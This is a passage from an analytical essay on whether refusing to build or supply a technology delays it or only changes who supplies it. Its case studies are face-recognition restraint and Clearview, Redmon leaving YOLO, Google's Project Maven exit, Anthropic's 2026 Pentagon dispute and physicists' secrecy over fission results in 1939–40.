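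Other companies shared this reluctance. In *I'd never seen such an audacious attack on anonymity before*, Hill recalls a federal workshop in Washington where industry representatives, officials and privacy advocates agreed only that nobody should release an app for identifying strangers. Schmidt didn't expect this restraint to hold. "Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," he said in 2011, according to Newser.

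### Clearview and PimEyes

Clearview, the company that went ahead, began under the name Smart Checker. Its founders included Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer who had moved in far-right circles in New York, and its first investor was Peter Thiel. Around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the founders used an early version to keep anti-fascists out of a party for his supporters. They mentioned this in a sales pitch to the Hungarian government, adding that they had tuned the software to spot people linked to George Soros's foundation. These uses are uncomfortably close to the one Schmidt had feared. Hill tells the story in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*.

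Hill came to think that Clearview had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one", as she put it in Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). Clearview combined billions of photographs from public pages, which had little protection against scraping, with good face recognition software that programmers had shared for anyone to use. Experts whom Hill consulted in 2019 had assumed that the company had made a technical leap.

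At first Clearview offered the app to hotels and grocery stores as well as police, and let potential investors try it. John Catsimatidis, who owns a chain of New York supermarkets, used it to find out who his daughter was having dinner with. By late 2019, according to the company's lawyer, more than 200 law enforcement agencies were using Clearview, but most of the public had never heard of it. When Hill asked police officers to run her photograph, Clearview noticed, told them to stop talking to her, and temporarily blocked results for her face. Her article appeared in January 2020.

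PimEyes sells the same ability to anybody. *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) traces it to two hackers in Poland. By 2023 a subscriber could search 2.8 billion faces for about $30 a month. PimEyes doesn't scrape social media, so it finds less than Clearview does. According to the Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate*, its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, wants people to search only for themselves or for others who have agreed, but relies on them to act "ethically". One user told the reporter that he looked up the real identities of actresses in pornographic films. PimEyes has since blocked searches for children's faces, and Michigan Public (2023) reported that it also blocks users in 27 countries, including China, Iran and Russia, in case governments use it against dissidents.

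### How much delay the large firms bought

Schmidt made his announcement five years and eight months before the party in Washington. The delay was a little shorter in Russia. Fortune (2016) reported in May of that year that men there were already using a phone app to identify women they saw on the street.

Both figures probably overstate what Google's restraint achieved. Google's app would have named only people who had signed up for it, so releasing it in 2011 wouldn't have given anyone what Clearview later sold. The technology wasn't ready either. *Automated facial recognition* (2011) quotes press coverage of a test that year in which Carnegie Mellon University researchers, using face recognition software Google had recently acquired, identified about a third of the people they tested from a snapshot. Accuracy improved greatly in the mid-2010s, as neural networks replaced older methods.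 If Google or Facebook could have launched something like Clearview in about 2014, their restraint delayed it by two or three years. That estimate is rough, and the 2014 date is its least certain part.

Smart Checker was already working at the party at about the time of Facebook's demonstration, so Facebook's secrecy did not delay the first such tool. It did limit how many people had one. Facebook could have put stranger recognition on the phones of well over a billion users, who had already supplied their names and pictures. Clearview ended up selling to the police, and PimEyes is much less well known than Facebook. More than fifteen years after Schmidt's announcement, no large American company offers the public a way to identify strangers, and this has probably protected more people than the initial delay did. The delay calculation for equal teams leaves out this benefit because it includes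 only the time until somebody succeeds.

The restraint may also have helped Clearview. Hill calls the company's strategy "ethical arbitrage", meaning that it made money by doing what others wouldn't. If Google had given away a face search, a start-up would have struggled to sell one. The careful companies therefore left the market to a less careful one, the outcome that people who make the replacement argument warn about.

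### What people did with the time

The delay did some good even if nobody used it to prepare. For a few more years, a woman leaving an abortion clinic could expect that the protesters outside wouldn't learn her name.

American lawmakers made little use of those years. The strongest law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, requires companies to get written consent before they collect data such as face measurements. It was passed in 2008, before Google's announcement, and probably helped cause the restraint through the lawsuit against Facebook. Congress passed nothing similar. Schmidt himself had urged governments not to rush into laws that might stifle innovation. By 2023, people in Europe and in a few states, including California and Virginia, could make Clearview delete their pictures, but Hill, who lives in New York, could not.

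Technical defences did not improve, and in some ways the situation got worse, because people kept posting photographs and programmers kept improving the software they shared. Hill once covered her mouth and nose as if with a surgical mask, and Clearview still found her. After her article appeared, several of the scraped sites sent letters telling Clearview to stop and to delete the photographs. As far as she knew in 2023, none of the sites had sued and Clearview had deleted nothing.

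The public could hardly object to Facebook's tool without knowing it existed. Google did announce its decision, but the experts' surprise in 2019 suggests that few people remembered it. After Hill exposed Clearview, four Canadian privacy offices opened investigations within about a month. That somewhat supports Kosinski and Wang's belief in warning people. But Hill was warning them about a product already in use, and she didn't have to build anything to do it.

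### After the exposure

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft halted sales of face recognition to the police, but police forces could still use Clearview. At least 600 agencies had used it by January 2020, and the company later put the number at 3,100, according to beSpacific's *Your Face Is Not Your Own*. The publicity presumably contributed to the increase. Police access still grew after the three companies withdrew, although it might have grown faster if they had stayed.

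The database also grew, from 3 billion faces to 30 billion by 2023 and then to 60 billion, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Officers have used it to solve terrible crimes. Hill told Fresh Air about a Homeland Security investigator who identified a child abuser from the background of someone else's photo of a bodybuilding convention. She also described Randall Reed, a Black man from Atlanta who spent a week in jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, after Clearview matched him to a security camera image.

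Regulators have found it hard to make Clearview change. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners concluded in 2021 that the company was carrying out mass surveillance, and told it to delete Canadians' facial data. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020, but it rejected the findings and didn't commit to deleting the data. In Britain it is still contesting a £7.5 million fine, which went before the Court of Appeal in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The company argues that its technology doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If that is true, deletion orders are a stronger tool than fines, provided regulators can enforce them against a company based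 abroad.

In the United States, Clearview has agreed to sell its database only to police agencies, which rules out supermarkets and hotels. An appeals court rejected a separate nationwide settlement with people whose photographs Clearview had collected, calling its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Federal agencies are still signing up. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

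Facebook held back for a time, shutting down face recognition on its social network in 2021. That year Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of its parent company, Meta, told staff that software that could name someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

Meta kept working on the idea. In June 2026, *WIRED* found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the phone app for Meta's camera glasses. Meta had been adding the feature's main components since January, according to *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026). NameTag would compare the faces the glasses saw with profiles stored on the wearer's phone, a narrower search than one of the whole web. Meta called the feature exploratory and said it had made no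 final decision. It removed the code a day after the story appeared. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was on about 50 million phones by then.

Families in Illinois and California sued over the software in September. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, sent Meta a list of privacy complaints about the glasses at the end of October and gave it until 25 November to respond. The quick removal suggests that public anger still worries Meta. But Meta had shipped most of a face recognition system without telling anyone, which is hard to reconcile with Bosworth's public debate.

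In 2023 most of the industry watchers in Allyn's report expected the large companies to release face search eventually, just as they had released chatbots after ChatGPT appeared. That could still happen. NameTag came close to being a limited version, but even after nearly ten years of Clearview, neither Google nor Meta offers a full one.

### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Joseph Redmon was much easier to replace. As a graduate student at the University of Washington, he helped create YOLO (You Only Look Once), which finds and labels the objects in an image. It processes the whole image in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video, and developers worldwide adopted it. When he released the third version in 2018, he already expected advertising companies and the military to use it widely, according to Clark (2020) in *Import AI 196*.

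On 20 February 2020 Redmon announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He wrote that he had loved the work, but its military uses and the threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". He announced this during an argument about NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which had just asked researchers to discuss the wider effects of their work in their papers, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reported that some colleagues sympathised, while others thought he was the sort of person who should carry on. This is the harm-reduction argument again, though it is hard to see how a more scrupulous author could have kept a free object detector away from armies.

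Other researchers published YOLOv4 two months later, and Synced's *YOLO Is Back! Version 4 Boasts Improved Speed and Accuracy* (2020) reported that many people in the field were relieved. When Redmon was asked about the new version, he replied, "doesn't matter what I think!" By 2025 the series had reached version 12.

The YOLOv4 team had probably started before Redmon left, because two months is a short time to develop and test a new detector. His departure may therefore have caused no delay. He had already published his methods and code, so he could withhold only his future work. Google, by contrast, had withheld a finished tool when few others could have built a good one, and most of the companies that could shared its reluctance. Redmon might have been harder to replace if he had stopped before publishing the first version, but he would have had to foresee how people would use it.

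## Military AI: refusals at Google and Anthropic

Two years before Redmon gave up computer vision over its military uses, thousands of Google employees protested against one such use at their own company. Google dropped the work, and another contractor took it on. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models without two restrictions, and the department signed up Anthropic's rivals. Both times the Pentagon had other suppliers available, so it matters whether the refusals changed the terms of the work or just who did it.

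### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with drone video. Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven's software searches such video for things like vehicles and people and draws boxes around possible targets, which an analyst then checks.

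Google was an early partner in the Pentagon's Project Maven. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. The company's leaders resisted at first but then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also published AI principles, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The contract was worth only a few million dollars (The Next Web, *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*), so leaving cost Google little at the time.

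Palantir, a data analysis company, took on the work shortly afterwards and is still the main contractor. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The project's main product, Maven Smart System, now does much more than label video. An officer can use it to select a target on a map, compare the aircraft and missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

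Google's departure didn't stop Maven, and nobody seems to have measured whether it delayed the project. It had more effect on Google, which stayed wary of defence work for some years, though that wariness faded. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which is the replacement argument applied to countries. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon was running a chatbot for its staff on Google's Gemini models.

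In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, and later about a thousand, signed a letter against the deal, but this time the company didn't back down. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists employees once used to organise. Google's leaders could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and they had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

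### The KAIST boycott

Outside pressure was more successful in 2018 at KAIST, a leading South Korean university. AI researchers elsewhere announced a boycott over its new weapons laboratory, and ended it when the university gave assurances about the laboratory's work.

The boycotters threatened to withhold their collaboration and good opinion, which a research university needs and can't buy from anyone else. This gave them leverage over the university even though South Korea could presumably have found someone else to do military AI research. The replacement argument misses this leverage because a supplier that its customer can easily replace may still depend on people who are hard to replace. Google's engineers were probably in a similar position that year, since the company could find other customers more easily than other experts in machine learning.

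This kind of pressure works only on institutions that care what researchers think. An arms manufacturer with its own engineers has much less to lose from an academic boycott. A university also gives up little by offering assurances if it never meant to build the weapons its critics feared, and outsiders can't easily check what happens in a military laboratory afterwards. The boycott got a public commitment from one institution, a modest result, but more than the Maven petition got from the Pentagon.

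### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for the public. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

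Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon different reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake might be. Surveillance worried him because AI makes possible things that lawmakers never considered. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and have an AI system assemble it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't prevent it. As models improve, the objection to autonomous weapons might lapse, but the objection to surveillance would get stronger.

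Pentagon officials said they didn't want to do either of these things but wouldn't let a private company have the final say, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Their argument was serious, because a commander who relies on a model can't have its supplier raising objections in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the restrictions.

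On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, because a government doesn't need to compel a supplier it can easily replace.

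Claude was hard to replace quickly, since connecting another model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude provided the language features of Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left. According to CSIS, Michael later admitted, "We were single-threaded on one vendor."

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including non-military business. As in the KAIST boycott, the threat was to the institution's other relationships, but this time the government made it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars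 in revenue in 2026, compared with the few million Google had given up over Maven.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, so two courts could reach opposite results. The designation that Anthropic challenged in California was made under a law that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that this designation and the wider ban were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after declaring the company a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

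Anthropic challenged the second designation, which rests on a 2018 government purchasing law, in the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's distrust of its supplier might be reason enough to exclude Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, finding "ample support" for it, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

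On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

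A complete victory in court wouldn't necessarily restore Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier. The courts are deciding how severely the government may punish a company that refuses, which will affect how many other companies are willing to refuse.

### Who took the work, and on what terms

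The Pentagon had a replacement before Amodei refused. By 23 February, xAI had agreed to supply its Grok models for classified systems. OpenAI announced a deal on the 27th, the day of Trump's order, and Google followed in late April. On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All this took about nine weeks, although connecting a model to a targeting system takes longer than signing a contract.

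| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Ban on mass surveillance | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | No power to see or block use |
| OpenAI | Ban on deliberate surveillance, including with bought data | Ban only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI keeps control |
| Google | Statement of intent, no binding ban | Statement of intent, no binding ban | Google must adjust them on request |
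| The other companies | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

*Limits in the Pentagon's contracts for classified work, as far as the companies or the press have revealed them.*

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions. Its clause on weapons adds little to the rules the Pentagon had already set for itself. It forbids the Pentagon to let the AI direct autonomous weapons on its own only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But no American law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, and the policy calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

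The surveillance clause is better. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. That goes beyond existing law. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. By then customers were boycotting ChatGPT, and some of OpenAI's staff had objected. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Anthropic's refusal probably helped cause the change by giving people something to compare OpenAI's contract with.

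OpenAI also argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It provides the models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. Anthropic's written bans were firmer, but the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". The cloud also offers less protection than OpenAI suggests, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets, even if it can't steer a drone that has lost its connection.

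Google proposed wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons during its talks with the Pentagon, The Information reported. Under the final contract, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google must also help change its safety settings if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the contract lacked even OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance.

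In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of all eight contracts and asked whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. Without the full terms, outsiders can't fully assess the refusal's effect, but the published terms suggest that it mostly changed which company supplied the Pentagon. The refusal probably led to one useful limit on surveillance in OpenAI's contract. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms, but Google signed a looser contract two months later, so that limit didn't become standard. Both known replacement contracts restrict autonomous weapons less than the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic did.

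### Refusing to build and refusing a use

The Maven petitioners wanted Google to stop building a military tool, whereas Anthropic had already built Claude and sold it to the military, and objected to two uses of it. This gave Anthropic more leverage than Redmon had when he left computer vision, because the Pentagon depended on a product the company could stop supplying. But Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has already installed, so its only protection was a contract. The Pentagon had also seen what a language model could do in Maven during the months it used Claude there, which presumably made it more eager to find another.

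Google recently did the reverse. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that lets a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Google had advanced in the contest and cited a lack of resources when it left, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The news came out on the day Google confirmed the Gemini deal. Declining the drone work while supplying Gemini makes some difference, because a general model still needs a good deal of engineering before it can command drones, and Google won't be doing that engineering. But another contractor could, possibly with Gemini's help, and The Next Web doubted that the distinction means much on a classified network, where Google can't see what anyone does with Gemini.

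### Leaving the work to less careful builders

The usual argument against both refusals is that the military will use AI anyway, so less harm will result if careful companies supply it. OpenAI said that the armed forces need strong models because potential adversaries are adopting them, and that its own safeguards were better than those in earlier deals. The contracts give the argument some support, since the Pentagon turned to companies with looser restrictions when the company with the firmest ones left.

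But a careful supplier reduces harm only while it can act on its care, and Hegseth's ultimatum was designed to prevent that. To stay, Anthropic would have had to give up the two restrictions that distinguished it from its rivals. It could still have trained its models more carefully than they did, but that wouldn't have helped much with surveillance, where a better model makes it easier to watch people. A less capable replacement may even do less harm there. In autonomous weapons, a less reliable replacement may do more harm by killing more people by mistake, so the case for staying is stronger. Amodei's answer was that Claude wasn't reliable enough for these weapons either.

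It is also hard to tell in advance which builders will be careful. In 2026, Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI did, so there is little reason to think its promises would have lasted if it had kept Maven in 2018 to handle the work more responsibly than Palantir.

Refusal would have had more force if several companies had refused together. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but both companies still signed contracts with the Pentagon. Michael has since promised that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model. With eight companies under contract, the next one to object will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

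## Nuclear fission: physicists who kept results secret

Google and Anthropic each acted alone in refusing the Pentagon, while their rivals signed contracts. In the spring of 1939, by contrast, a few physicists tried to get every laboratory outside the dictatorships to withhold the same uranium results. A group in Paris declined, and the plan collapsed within about a week. A year later, American physicists set up a similar hold on publication, and it worked. Historians disagree about whether withholding its most famous result, a measurement of graphite, affected the war.

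### Why the number of neutrons mattered

At the end of 1938, physicists and chemists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. Each fission releases only a tiny amount of energy, so the important question was whether it also releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Suppose each fission releases n neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them split another nucleus. Each fission then causes k = n × f more. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows. n is actually about 2.5, so at least 40 per cent of the neutrons have to split another nucleus to sustain the reaction. If n had been less than 1, no reactor or bomb could have worked, and the physicists would have had no reason to worry.

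### The attempt of 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the leading British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

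When the news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took the idea to Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, about bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He promised to cable if physicists in America decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was, but he didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

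The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, voted to delay publication, and Fermi voted against. Fermi said that "after all this is a democracy" and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected the French to agree to secrecy eventually, because otherwise Columbia would see their results while they saw none of Columbia's.

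On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was safe. Until then, manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr doubted the work could be kept secret but went along with the plan.

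The French cabled back that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, because the neutrons that group had detected appeared some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. When Szilard explained this, Joliot replied that he still favoured publishing.

Joliot's group had other reasons. They disliked secrecy on principle, and they needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. They couldn't believe that everyone would keep to such a pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also thought a bomb was many years away, since the only kind anyone had imagined would need tons of natural uranium. In his letters to Szilard that April, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement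 but said it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work.

Joliot was making a form of the replacement argument, and he overestimated his competition. The French believed that scientists everywhere were trying to count the neutrons, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was running a similar experiment, and it was offering to wait. Others would presumably have measured the number eventually, so a pact could have delayed the discovery but not prevented it.

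The French estimate, between three and four neutrons per fission, appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Two groups of German scientists wrote to their government about it, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Both countries soon had official research programmes. Szilard had nearly secured an agreement to keep such results secret, but one refusal was enough to make the estimate public.

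### The publication hold of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing about fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper with detailed reactor calculations and asked the editor not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Szilard thought that young physicists who withheld their work should get extra pay, but the government's uranium committee did nothing. At the committee's April meeting, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

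In late May, Louis Turner, at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he was thinking of publishing. In it, he predicted that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element in a reactor, and that this element could undergo fission. Without realising it, Turner had described how to make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied an official policy that didn't yet exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

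The first step of Turner's process got into print anyway. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93 by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They hadn't seen any connection with bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then found a way to stop such accidents. He chaired a small committee on uranium publications at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Committee members reviewed the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors'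 public spirit. Within weeks the system covered American fission research, more than a year before the country entered the war. When Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted their results to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference, 2021).

### Why the second attempt held

The second attempt needed fewer people to agree. In 1939 the plan depended on laboratories in several countries, and any of them could ruin it by publishing. By June 1940 the French and British had their own reasons to keep quiet, so Breit had to persuade only Americans. Soviet physicists could still publish, but they didn't have the American results.

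By now the Americans also shared the refugees' fear of Germany. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, records that in 1939 American-born physicists were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed to be done. In June 1940, as the French army retreated, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have "been opposed to any such procedure".

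Breit's control of the journals mattered most for authors who did not know their work was dangerous. Nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*. Tate had also known about the 1939 plan, but it relied mainly on authors to recognise dangerous results and withhold them. Under Breit's system, an editor could send a paper like McMillan and Abelson's to people who would recognise the danger.

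Both schemes protected priority by recording when authors submitted their papers, so that protection can't by itself explain why the schemes turned out differently. It settled disputes among people who had joined, but the French were worried about rivals who hadn't. By mid-1940 few such rivals were left. Breit could also write to editors as a committee chairman, while the French had heard about the 1939 plan from Szilard and Weisskopf. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes Fermi's later recollection that he and others had "agreed privately to delay further publications", but Fermi left out how hard he had resisted.

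### The graphite measurement

Slow neutrons split uranium more easily than fast ones, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, then made the same request.

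Physicists express absorption as the area of the target that each atom presents to a neutron, here in millibarns. Anderson and Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0. In Germany, Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a carbon reactor would become impossible at 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, built a sphere 110 centimetres across from the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity. They put a neutron source at the centre and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbs them. The absorption is then

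σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. They had expected L to be 61 centimetres, but it was 36, which gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. That left 7.5 for the carbon itself, with an error of 1 either way. Bothe concluded that even very pure carbon would hardly do.

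The German project relied on heavy water and never got enough of it. Werner Heisenberg, its leading theorist, later blamed Bothe's experiment. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing the American figure would have exposed the mistake and so might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. They recalculated his result as 7.7 millibarns, mainly because physicists in both countries had been using a σₛ value about a fifth too low. Carbon accounts for only 3.2 millibarns, and boron accounts for most of the rest. Boron absorbs neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as carbon, so seven boron atoms per million were enough to double the absorption. When Bothe burned the graphite, much of the boron escaped as vapour instead of remaining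 in the ash.

German officials learned of this problem. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported in April 1941 that boron might explain Bothe's result. In February 1942 an army review noted the boron but called it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed to make both graphite and steel. The Americans were luckier, because a Pennsylvania oil company produced coke with unusually little boron. In May 1942 a test with graphite made from this coke brought k to 0.995, and that December Fermi used slightly purer graphite to get a self-sustaining reaction.

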